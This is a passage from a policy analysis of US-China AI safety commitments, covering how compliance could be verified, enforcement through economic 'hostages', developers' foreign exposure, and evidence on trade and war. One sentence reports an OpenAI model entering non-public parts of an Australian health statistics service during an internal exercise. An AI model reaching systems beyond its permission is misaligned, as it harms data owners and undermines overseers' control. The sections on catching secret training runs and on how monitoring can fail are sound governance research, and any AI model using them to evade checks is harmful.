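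Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed separate commitments in December 2024 through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about how their models work. The commitments have no equivalent of the Seoul rule against developing a model whose risks are too high, so a company could keep these commitments and still release a model that a Seoul signatory would have to withhold.

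Both pledges are voluntary, and neither gives a foreign government a right to inspect or punish. Domestic law can add a penalty. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a developer's promise more believable to Californians, but Beijing can't impose the fine or check the evidence behind it. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested in an interview with Yuyuan Tantian that his state could start cooperating with China before the slower federal government does.

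### What a rival government could see

An episode from spring 2026 shows how long a serious failure can stay hidden from the country it endangers. During the war between the United States and Iran, American military analysts used an AI chatbot to process intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship. According to Huxiu, the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN made the episode public on 18 September, in an account based on four sources. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

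The operation wouldn't have broken the promise Bessent later described, because humans took part throughout. It might have been a reportable incident if the channel had existed, but the two governments would first have had to agree that it was serious. An outside government would have learned of it only because people with inside knowledge talked to journalists.

Developers also hold much of the evidence about their own failures. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. A company that expected such a disclosure to lead to its government losing a factory abroad would have a reason to stay quiet, so a harsh penalty can make detection less likely if monitoring depends on voluntary reports.

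Hardware is easier to watch because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in large buildings that use a great deal of power. Satellites and electricity records can help a rival find those buildings, but they can't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a dangerous new model or to answer customers' questions. An agreement to limit the size of data centres would therefore be easier to check than an agreement to test every model before release.

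Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check what AI chips are being used for. Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run, including the data and the code. Inspectors would then read the snapshots on a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the recorded training to see whether the snapshots matched. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of a secret one. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could secretly gather a large stock.

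Inspectors can have a good chance of finding a secret run by checking only a few chips at random. Suppose the run uses a share v of the declared chips, and checking any one of those would expose it. If inspectors check n declared chips at random, their chance of finding the run is about 1 − (1 − v)^n. If the run uses 1 percent of the chips, 100 checks find it about 63 percent of the time and 300 checks about 95 percent. The calculation covers only declared chips, so it doesn't apply to a run in a building the inspectors don't know about, which checks elsewhere can't find.

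*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states that deeply distrust each other could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, some of them with existing hardware and minor modifications. This is more hopeful than the common view that nobody can inspect software. However, the equipment may not be in place yet, and either government might refuse to let the other install it.

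Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious about timing. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI development and deployment involving thousands of high-end chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Anyone breaking the rules would have to defeat several of these at once. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices, and Baker and colleagues say research must advance significantly before states could be confident in the results.

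Methods that rely on people could start sooner, since they need no new chips. They may work less well in a country where employees would risk prison for reporting a secret project to foreign inspectors. The ship episode suggests that leaks can expose an American failure after some months. There is less reason to expect a similar leak from China, so under the same agreement the two governments may face different values of p, the chance that the other side detects a breach.

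Inspection can also harm honest parties, because a device that shows what a chip is computing may reveal a company's methods or a military secret. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, expects cooperation to begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and warns that distrust could delay even those. Neutral data centres might ease this concern by moving some of the chips out of both countries' control.

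The methods that Baker and colleagues describe don't fit the presidents' promises. A weapon may run a small model on its own hardware, far from any data centre, and the link between an AI system and nuclear command lies inside one of the most secret parts of a state. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which could partly automate a nuclear counterattack, went into service in 1985, but the public learned of it only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

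Rules for large developers would suit these methods better. Abiri argues that the dialogue should next address what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Bessent expected the two sides to compare testing methods, which could be a first step. A shared test would give inspectors something definite to check, unlike "human control", which can mean anything from a careful review to a single click.

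### Why a hidden breach makes the hostage useless

A government that cheats without being caught keeps its hostage, just as an honest government does. If the chance of detection, p, is zero, the size of the hostage does not affect whether the government cheats. The exposure still puts the firm at risk of arbitrary seizure, without improving safety.

Detecting a breach late can be almost as bad as missing it, so a rule about an early step, such as gathering the chips, is more useful than a rule about the finished model.

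Monitors can also accuse a government that has kept its promise. Separating such false alarms from other causes of arbitrary seizure shows how much they weaken a hostage. Let f be the chance that monitors report a breach when there was none, and suppose that the holder responds to true and false reports in the same way. The hostage then binds if

(p − f)·q·(1 − s)·a·K > T − R.

Only the difference between p and f deters cheating, so a test that accuses honest and cheating governments equally often is no better than no test. In the earlier example, with p at 0.5 and no arbitrary seizure, the hostage had to be worth more than 200. If f is 0.1, it must be worth more than 250. If f is 0.25, it must be worth more than 400, and an honest government would expect to lose more than 40 from false alarms. The deal is worth only 30 to that government, so it would refuse to sign.

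This is why the unsettled definition of a serious incident matters so much. A vague rule makes a real breach easier to deny. It also lets the holder call ordinary conduct a breach, which raises f, and more sensors wouldn't solve either problem.

### Whether to tie AI talks to trade

Even a clear and verifiable rule needs a penalty, and the obvious penalties are trade penalties. China and the United States already discuss AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. They held their September exchange on AI there, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and China's commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong said follow-up work would continue under the same mechanism. 央视新闻's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese state television report, names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the leaders of the AI exchange. Both also lead their countries' trade talks.

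The officials have kept the exports that matter most to AI firms out of the trade bargain. Huxiu reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said controls on chip exports to China were not on the agenda. The trade board that the presidents set up in May deals with "non-sensitive goods", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* infers that AI, advanced chips and export controls remain outside it. The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the goods under discussion as mostly things like farm products and holiday decorations.

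Bessent has argued for keeping safety separate from economic rivalry. He said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that the race for AI supremacy would not affect it. MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal for a purely technical dialogue is consistent with this view. Recent events also give it some support. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs, and China still took part in the AI talks later that month. If each side had made cooperation on safety depend on settling that dispute, the talks might not have happened.

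Chinese officials have been less willing to separate AI safety from export controls. American officials said before the 2024 Geneva meeting that their technology controls were not negotiable, but the Chinese delegation still objected there to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Beijing finds it hard to discuss the shared dangers of AI while the United States is trying to limit China's access to chips. The United States could ease those limits if China kept a safety agreement and reimpose them if China broke it.

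Policymakers had the same disagreement during the Cold War. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wanted progress on arms control to depend on Soviet conduct elsewhere, an approach known as linkage. Cyrus Vance, President Carter's secretary of state, thought limits on nuclear weapons were worth having in themselves and resisted tying them to Soviet actions in Africa. His colleague Zbigniew Brzezinski disagreed. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II arms treaty. The Senate never approved it, although both countries largely kept to its limits for several years.

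China has also used linkage. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. A broad link between AI and trade would expose an AI agreement to the same risk of being suspended over a separate dispute, and the trade relationship is unsettled. In September the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months.

Supporters of linkage are right that a promise without consequences is weak when a party can gain by cheating. Their opponents are also right that a consequence available for every dispute protects no particular promise. A narrower link would address both concerns. The two governments could name certain licences or assets that a proven breach of the AI agreement would put at risk, and agree not to touch them in disputes over tariffs or Taiwan. This follows Schelling's advice about negotiators who may discuss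 only cheese and cars. The separation would be hard to maintain, because the officials who would have to leave those assets alone also look for leverage in every other negotiation.

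## How exposed the leading AI developers are

A narrow link between trade and AI safety needs assets that the two governments could name in advance, and the developers themselves have few such assets. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the maker of the Claude models filed on 26 October before its first public sale of shares. A company that sells shares to the American public must tell investors about serious threats to its business, and investors can sue over a danger it left out. It therefore has a reason to be frank about its exposure, and perhaps to overstate it.

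In *The China Clause*, Zhou (2026) reviews the references to China in Anthropic's filing. The company warns that it could lose customers with Chinese links, that outsiders could copy or steal its models, and that a crisis over Taiwan could interrupt its supply of chips. It also warns that Beijing could respond to American restrictions by limiting access to American models. Zhou's list of risks does not include the seizure of a Chinese office or data centre.

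About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) gives the year's total as $4.585 billion, so foreign customers paid roughly $1.5 billion. Little of that probably came from China, because Anthropic doesn't offer its services there and in September 2025 also stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

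### Rules that have shrunk direct exposure

Anthropic's September 2025 ban applies to any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the ban on the grounds that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. The ban also covers customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

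An Anthropic executive put the cost of blocking sales to Chinese firms in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). If that meant $200 million, it was about 4 percent of the company's 2025 revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, when revenue reached $11.6 billion, Anthropic took in that much in less than two days. The lost business would probably have grown too, so the 2026 comparison understates the loss.

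Even so, it would have been weak security for a government's promise. In the earlier example with no arbitrary seizure, only a fifth of the firm's loss counted against cheating. At that rate, a threat to $200 million of sales would deter only breaches worth less than $40 million. The ban also shows that a developer can easily remove a hostage of this kind, since Anthropic needed only to change its terms of service.

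OpenAI and Google have kept more business with Chinese-owned companies. Both confirmed in a Financial Times investigation that they supply Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to China's military. *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (The News International, 2026) explains that the sales were legal because American export controls targeted particular entities and places, and Singapore was not one of them.

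OpenAI and Google restrict Chinese access differently. OpenAI gives no direct access in China but accepts Chinese-owned customers where it can monitor compliance, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). Google offers its AI products in Hong Kong and Singapore, and concedes that customers can easily get around purely geographic limits. Anthropic also admits that its stricter ban is hard to enforce.

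Both sides have something to lose from each sale in Singapore. OpenAI would lose revenue if Beijing told Alibaba to stop buying, and Alibaba would lose a tool if Washington told OpenAI to stop selling. In June 2026, OpenAI itself cut off users linked to Alibaba whom it suspected of distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. But OpenAI has many other customers and Alibaba builds its own models, so neither government could expect such a threat to change the other's policy on AI.

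Government rules limit staff and investors as well as sales. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts American companies from giving some data to suppliers, employees and investors in China or with certain Chinese connections. Zhou adds that some foreign nationals may need official permission to see Anthropic's technology or source code, even inside the United States. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has also barred many American investments in Chinese AI companies or required investors to report them. These rules protect secrets but also discourage companies from having the offices, staff and shareholdings that a rival government could use as collateral.

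China restricts American developers too. Since August 2023 it has required providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Decoder reports that it officially blocks Claude and ChatGPT. The absence of OpenAI's products has spurred the growth of models from Alibaba and Baidu, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). If China offered to admit American developers on condition that Washington kept an AI agreement, the offer would therefore be worth less now than it would have been before those competitors existed.

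### Twelve developers compared

The table lists what each American developer has within the Chinese government's reach, and what each Chinese developer has within the American government's. An item marked "Not researched" may well have a public answer. The label doesn't mean that the company is hiding something or that it has nothing to lose.

| Developer | Sales | Offices, staff and data centres | Investors | Inputs, suppliers and owners |
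|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans sales to China and, since September 2025, to firms more than 50 percent Chinese-owned | Head office in San Francisco; any presence in China not researched | Not researched | Chips from Taiwan; computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| OpenAI | No direct access in China; sells to some Chinese-owned firms elsewhere | Not researched | Not researched | Chips from Taiwan |
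| Google | AI services in Hong Kong and Singapore, including to Chinese-owned firms | Not researched | Not researched | Chips from Taiwan |
| Microsoft | About 1.5 percent of group revenue came from China in 2024 | Research laboratory in Beijing, opened in 1998; current staff not researched | Not researched | Chips from Taiwan |
| Meta | About $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, or 11 percent of revenue | Not researched | Not researched | Chips from Taiwan |
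| xAI | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Chips from Taiwan; Elon Musk, who controls it, also runs Tesla, which has a factory in Shanghai |
| Alibaba | Not researched | Runs data centres for cloud customers; share in the United States not researched | Shares trade in New York and Hong Kong | American models, through its Singapore unit |
| ByteDance | Kept just under 20 percent of TikTok's American business in January 2026 | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
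| DeepSeek | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips in 2024 |
| Moonshot | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Alibaba was a large shareholder in 2024 |
| Zhipu | Not researched | Not researched | Shares trade in Hong Kong | On a US export blacklist since January 2025 |
| MiniMax | More than 70 percent of revenue came from outside mainland China in January to September 2025; American share not researched | Not researched | Shares trade in Hong Kong | Not researched |

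Meta's figure comes from its annual report for 2024. Its social networks don't operate in mainland China, but Chinese exporters buy ads on them to reach customers abroad. Microsoft's figure comes from its president Brad Smith's testimony to a congressional committee in June 2024. Both figures cover the whole corporate group, so losing Chinese revenue wouldn't necessarily affect either company's AI business. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to 2027, so investors don't yet have a prospectus to compare with Anthropic's.

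A large foreign share of revenue can still be a small amount of money. MiniMax, a Shanghai company known for its chatbot and video apps, reported total revenue of about $53 million for those nine months in its Hong Kong prospectus, so at least $37 million came from outside mainland China. Washington can easily restrict only the part that comes from American customers or from customers who pay through American app stores. China Focus notes that Chinese developers are selling access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, largely beyond the direct control of Washington or Beijing. Many developers also let anyone download their models for free, which brings in no revenue that Washington could threaten.

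### Exposure through suppliers and parent companies

Anthropic owns little in China, but it depends on much larger suppliers. It has committed to spend more than $530 billion on computing over the next eight to ten years, including about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to 虎嗅网. All three also resell Anthropic's models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Distribution partners such as Amazon and Google brought in about 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, so harm to one of them could reduce both Anthropic's supply of computing and its revenue.

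Penalties on a supplier expose an AI developer only if they interrupt the supply, and most of what Beijing could do to these companies would not. If it shut Microsoft out of the Chinese market, Microsoft would lose a small part of its revenue, but its data centres elsewhere would keep running Claude. Chinese controls on rare earths could interrupt the supply by slowing the production of equipment that data centres need, but they would also hurt many other buyers.

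Parent companies differ because the AI developer is part of the same business. If Beijing stopped Chinese exporters from advertising on Facebook, Meta's shareholders would lose money, and the executives responsible for its AI models would have to explain the loss. Meta would then have good reason to press Washington to keep an AI agreement. But the ban would also deprive Chinese exporters of a way to find customers, which makes Beijing less likely to impose it.

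These sums are far larger than Anthropic's lost Chinese sales but may still be too small. Suppose Meta lost all $18 billion of its Chinese advertising revenue in a year, and the US government counted the full amount as a loss to the company, even though Meta would save some costs and win some other advertisers. If a fifth of that loss counted against cheating, the threat would deter breaches worth up to about $3.6 billion a year. Anthropic alone has committed at least $53 billion a year to computing, if its payments are spread evenly over ten years. A government that valued a lead in AI at close to what its companies spend pursuing it would not give up that lead to protect Meta's Chinese advertising.

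Ownership links can be looser still. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and Musk controls both. He also runs Tesla, which earned about a fifth of its revenue in China in 2024. A threat to Tesla's Shanghai factory might influence Musk, but Tesla has other shareholders, and most of them have no say over xAI. The factory would work as a hostage for the American government's promise only if Musk could persuade Washington to act on his behalf. His influence there has risen and fallen over the past few years, so Beijing would find it hard to judge the hostage's value.

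The American government can reach Chinese developers through their suppliers in a way that Beijing can't easily match. A state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad. If a Chinese developer rents chips in an American company's data centre in a third country, Washington can order that company to stop serving it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measures how far this authority might extend. The researchers collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024, and recorded who operated each one.

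| Operator's home country | Share of all projects | Share by investment value | Share by value among projects with reported AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |

Richardson and colleagues use investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity. They cite an estimate that 54 percent of the world's capacity is inside the United States. If American companies operated 48 percent of the remainder, about 76 percent of world capacity would be within reach of American law. That figure is probably too high. Many facilities in China don't appear in public records, and the researchers found no operator for projects worth 36 percent of the total value. A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control, since the host country may object and the operator may resist.

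A host state could also use the same connection to detect a breach. Richardson and colleagues refer to earlier proposals that operators keep records and check AI companies' promises about their use of computing. An American operator might notice an undeclared Chinese training run on its own machines, report it and then cut off the customer. This raises both the chance of detection, p, and the size of the hostage in the inequality. This method works only for computing that Chinese developers rent from American companies, and a developer planning to cheat would have good reason to train in China instead.

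### Why a shared chip factory is a poor hostage

Developers in both countries rely on chips from Taiwan. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the most advanced chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. 翁 (2026), in *Anthropic遞交IPO上市申請 文件指晶片集中台灣具重大風險*, reports that Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that chip production is heavily concentrated in Taiwan, which faces natural disasters and geopolitical risk. Anthropic also warns of shortages of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips and comes from South Korea and the United States. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*, adds that Anthropic's capacity depends on a small group of chip and memory suppliers, mostly in East Asia.

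For Anthropic, losing its supply of advanced chips from Taiwan would be far worse than losing its Chinese customers. Zhou reports that the company lists war, a blockade, tariffs and economic coercion among the events that could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. Other developers could not easily make up the shortage, because they would be short of the same chips. Judged only by the size of the loss, Taiwan's chip supply looks like an adequate hostage for a safety agreement, unlike the developers' own assets.

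But nobody holds these factories hostage. China claims Taiwan but doesn't control it. To keep TSMC's chips from American developers, Beijing would have to blockade the island, attack it or coerce its government. China's own electronics industry and countries that had no part in the AI agreement would lose chips too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a factory in China is worth 100 to its American owner and 5 to the Chinese city around it. Beijing can destroy that 100 while losing only 5, so its threat is believable. Now suppose that American developers would lose 1,000 without Taiwan's chips, but China would lose 600 and might also have to fight a war. The threatened loss is ten times larger, but Beijing is much less likely to impose it. If the chance of punishment, q, is 80 percent for the factory and 1 percent for the chips, the larger threat deters only about an eighth as much.

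Beijing also couldn't scale the penalty to the breach. Even a limited blockade of Taiwan in response to a minor breach, such as a late safety report, would risk a much wider conflict. If a blockade did come, the likely cause would be the dispute over the island itself, so most of the danger counts as arbitrary seizure.

Washington has more leverage over the same factories. TSMC uses American software and equipment, and American export rules already limit which advanced chips it may make for Chinese customers. American officials can refuse one Chinese company and approve another without harming Taiwan. Chinese developers' access to the factories is therefore closer to a hostage held by Washington, while American developers' dependence on them is a shared danger.

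Dependence on Taiwan may still discourage war, because each government has reason to keep the factories working. This incentive could weaken as the United States and China build alternatives. TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona, while Chinese manufacturers are trying to replace the chips that American rules block from reaching China. If China succeeded first, a crisis in Taiwan would harm it less than it would harm the United States, and Beijing would have less reason to avoid one.

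### Whether the two sides have enough to lose

China Focus observes that the collapse in relations has discouraged developers on both sides from expanding into the other's market. It describes this as an advantage, because governments can agree on rules before companies have subsidiaries they could use to get around them. But a government that wants collateral needs the rival's developers to have plants and customers in its territory that they can't quickly move, and current rules discourage both.

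Anthropic's case suggests that developers have too little exposure through their own foreign assets and sales. The sums are much larger in the wider corporate groups and supply chains, and chipmakers may have more to lose in China than any developer. But a large sum helps only if its owner can influence the government and the rival state can take it without too much harm to itself. Meta may have enough influence, but the advertising revenue it has at stake is still small compared with the possible gains from AI. A rival state could not take Taiwan's factories without harming itself too much.

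Norris, a scholar of economic statecraft, argues that leverage disappears once the target can buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price. By this test, the sales in Singapore provide no leverage. Advanced chips do for now, because China's own manufacturers can't yet match the best American designs. That makes access to these chips the most promising hostage, meaning something China would lose if it broke its promise.

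The two sides would also lose different things. American companies would mostly lose revenue from China, and a developer that loses a market can keep training models with money from elsewhere. Chinese developers would lose American chips and rented computing power, which would slow their research. The penalty would therefore both punish Beijing and reduce what it could gain from a secret race. That makes it a better answer to the power shift problem than a loss of sales, provided that it comes before the decisive training run and that China hasn't stockpiled enough chips to finish that run.

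The United States has weakened its leverage over Chinese AI developers by already restricting their access to the best chips, whether or not China keeps any promise about AI. A developer that already can't buy an advanced chip has nothing to lose from a threat to withhold it. Zhipu, on the US export blacklist since January 2025, has less to fear from new controls than a company that can still buy freely. Restoring some access would help only if China believed that the United States wouldn't withdraw it again over an unrelated dispute.

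Remote access to American models would be easier to withdraw and restore than a shipment of chips, which the buyer keeps. The June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models suggests how quickly access can be withdrawn. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told companies to look for internal tools that used the models and consider disabling those tools until they confirmed that access was lawful. A Chinese company that had built such tools would be affected by a suspension immediately. It would also have reason to keep a Chinese model ready as a replacement, which would reduce the value of access as a hostage.

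The exposures need not be equal for an exchange to work, because the two governments may gain different amounts from cheating. Roussel and colleagues describe one case in which a laggard races to catch up with a leader content to pause. If China were that laggard, America's hold over China's chip supply would give it leverage over the side with more to gain from cheating. But Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests that the American promise needs backing too, and China has little hold over American developers that it could use without badly hurting itself.

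## What statistics on trade and war show

All the trade between two countries is worth far more than the foreign property of their AI developers. If the fear of losing that trade does not restrain governments, the fear of losing one chipmaker's sales probably won't either. Commercial peace theory holds that the fear of losing trade does restrain governments from going to war, and political scientists and economists have tested this on records of trade and fighting that go back to 1870.

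### How trade could prevent a war

In the simplest account of how trade discourages war, a country that fights a trading partner loses cheap imports and paying customers, so it has a reason to settle a dispute it might otherwise fight over. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) quotes Montesquieu's eighteenth-century version of this idea, that two nations that trade become dependent on each other.

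Some people lose more from a war than others, and they can press their government for restraint. *Mutually Assured Disruption* (Christensen 2023) applies to war an argument that the political scientist Helen Milner made about tariffs in 1988. Companies that import parts and export finished goods tend to oppose tariffs, which raise the price of their parts and invite retaliation against their products. A war would hurt them even more. But other industries profit from conflict, and in one version of the model in *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig 2025), lobbying makes war more likely if those industries have more influence than the ones that lose. An AI developer with customers abroad and large military contracts at home could lobby either way.

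*Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) argues that the usual accounts of how trade prevents war do not fit what scholars had learned about why wars start. If both governments know that one of them would lose more from a war, the other can demand a larger concession. Trade then changes the terms of a settlement without making one more likely. On this view, wars start because each side is unsure how far the other will go, and economic ties help by letting a leader show resolve without fighting. When a leader threatens force, investors may sell the country's assets and move their money abroad. A leader who persists despite those losses is probably serious, so the opponent can give way before fighting starts.

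*Observing the capitalist peace* (2014) reports that countries with open capital markets tend to have fewer military disputes and wars. Market losses in a crisis can signal that a government is willing to fight, but that signal is less useful for a safety commitment, because a party to an AI agreement needs to know whether the other side is secretly cheating.

### Results from many pairs of countries

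Most tests compare pairs of countries year by year and look for militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Few of these disputes are wars. The main analysis by Martin and colleagues, which excludes mere threats, covers 223,788 observations, each of one pair in one year. Of these, 1,223 include a dispute, and 134 of those disputes were wars, with at least 1,000 military deaths.

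The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett published some of the best-known evidence for the theory in 1999. For each pair of countries, they divided the trade between the two by the size of each economy and used the smaller figure, because the less dependent state is freer to fight. If the trade equals 2 percent of one economy and 10 percent of the other, the pair scores 2. Pairs with higher scores had fewer disputes, even after Oneal and Russett accounted for democracy, alliances, distance and military power.

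Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using data from before the Second World War. Low or moderate dependence went with fewer disputes, but extensive dependence went with more, and trade ties made no difference to outright war. She measured dependence as a partner's share of a country's total trade. A country that trades very little, but almost entirely with one partner, scores high on her measure and low on Oneal and Russett's. Martin and colleagues also point out that she did not control for distance. Neighbours trade more and fight more, so ignoring distance can make trade appear to cause conflict.

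Gartzke, Li and Boehmer found that capital ties were associated with peace even after they controlled for trade and democracy. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Gartzke argued that economic development, open capital markets and similarity between countries' foreign policy interests explain the peace that other scholars had credited to democracy. This research is not very reassuring about the United States and China, because China still restricts cross-border capital flows.

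| Study | Years | Measure of economic ties | Link with militarised disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneal and Russett | 1885–1992 | Trade between the pair as a share of the less dependent economy | Fewer disputes with more trade |
| Barbieri | 1870–1938 | Trade with the partner as a share of all trade | More disputes when dependence is extensive |
| Gartzke and colleagues | 1951–1985 | Capital and monetary ties, as well as trade | Fewer disputes with stronger capital ties |
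| Gartzke | 1950–1992 | Open capital markets and economic development | Fewer disputes with more of either |
| Martin and colleagues | 1950–2000 | Imports as a share of the economy, from the partner and from everyone else | Fewer disputes with more trade inside the pair, more with more trade outside it |

Martin and colleagues argue that trade between two countries should make conflict between them less likely, while their trade with the rest of the world should make it more likely. A country with many other suppliers and customers loses less by fighting any one trading partner.

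For countries less than 1,000 km apart, the estimated chance of a dispute in 2000 was 4.46 percent. If trade within each pair had stayed at its 1970 level, the chance would have been 4.81 percent. If only trade with other countries had stayed at its 1970 level, it would have been 3.41 percent. With both at their 1970 levels, it would have been 3.67 percent, so thirty years of globalisation raised the risk for nearby countries by about a fifth. For countries more than 2,000 km apart, the effects were extremely small.

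The United States and China are much farther apart than that. But Martin and colleagues use distance as a rough guide to which countries have something to fight about, such as a border or an ethnic minority, and the United States and China already disagree over Taiwan. The average for distant countries may therefore understate how much trade matters between these two.

The result for outside trade also applies to firms. Each customer a chipmaker finds outside China makes losing its Chinese sales less harmful, even if those sales do not shrink.

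### Does trade cause peace?

Countries that get along trade more, so trade and peace could go together even if trade did nothing to prevent war. Martin and colleagues found that trade between two countries fell by 22 to 38 percent during a military conflict, depending on the method, and took about 17 years to recover fully. Hostility short of war can also reduce trade. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) estimates that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

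As a precaution, Martin and colleagues compared disputes with trade four years earlier. They also compared each pair of countries with itself over time, which removes the influence of lasting differences between pairs, such as a shared culture. In that comparison, trade with other countries still made conflict within the pair more likely, but trade between the two no longer made it less likely. They attribute the lost effect to poor trade records for countries in conflict, and conclude from their other tests that both effects are real. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence remains weaker for the peaceful effect of trade between two countries, on which commercial peace theory depends.

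In 2004 Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny addressed this problem by estimating two equations together. One explained trade by conflict and by economic influences such as the size of the two economies. The other explained conflict by trade and by political influences such as alliances. In the second equation they replaced actual trade, which already reflects past hostility, with the trade predicted from outside influences. Predicted trade should not reflect that hostility, provided that at least some of those influences affect conflict only through trade.

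"Trade Still Follows the Flag" found that conflict still reduced trade, but trade no longer reduced conflict. *Rivalries war and trade* lists it among several studies in which disputes reduced trade, though other researchers found little or no such effect.

In 2010 Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied that Keshk and his co-authors had not properly accounted for distance and the size of countries. Large neighbours have more to trade and more to fight about, so omitting either factor can hide a peaceful effect of trade. When Hegre, Oneal and Russett included both, they again found that trade reduced conflict. The result depended heavily on which factors the researchers included.

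In *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked instead for changes in trade that politics had not caused. They used data from 1962 to 2014, a period when better aircraft made trade cheaper between countries with a long sea route and a short air route. Lithuania and Iraq, for example, are 14,000 km apart by sea but less than 3,000 km by air. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aircraft did little for their trade. If pairs like Lithuania and Iraq then became less likely to fight than pairs like Germany and Norway, the extra trade is a likely reason.

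*How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article one of the researchers co-wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that doubling trade between two countries reduces their chance of military conflict by roughly 30 percent. The effects were largest in East and Southeast Asia. The researchers got a similar result from the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

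This is the strongest evidence that trade itself prevents some conflicts, because it relies less on choosing the right controls. But disputes are rare to begin with. In the full data of Martin and colleagues, a pair of countries had a 0.45 percent chance of a dispute in an average year, which a 30 percent fall would reduce to about 0.3 percent. Cheaper flights also carry tourists, students and officials, so some of the effect may come from personal contact.

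Other recent work gives less support to the idea that trade reduces conflict. *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) sorts pairs of countries into classes with different patterns of conflict. More trade was associated with slightly fewer disputes in two of the classes, but the overall effects were minimal and inconclusive.

### A model of the United States and China

It is hard to apply an average over thousands of pairs to two nuclear-armed powers. Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig therefore modelled the United States and China directly. They combined detailed trade data with a bargaining game that begins when a dispute has already arisen:

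1. Each leader privately learns how costly a war would be for his or her own country.
2. Each announces a cost, which may be false. A negative cost means that the country would gain from war.
3. If the two announced costs add up to more than zero, the countries settle. The one that announced the higher cost makes a concession worth half the difference.
4. If they add up to zero or less, the talks fail and war begins.

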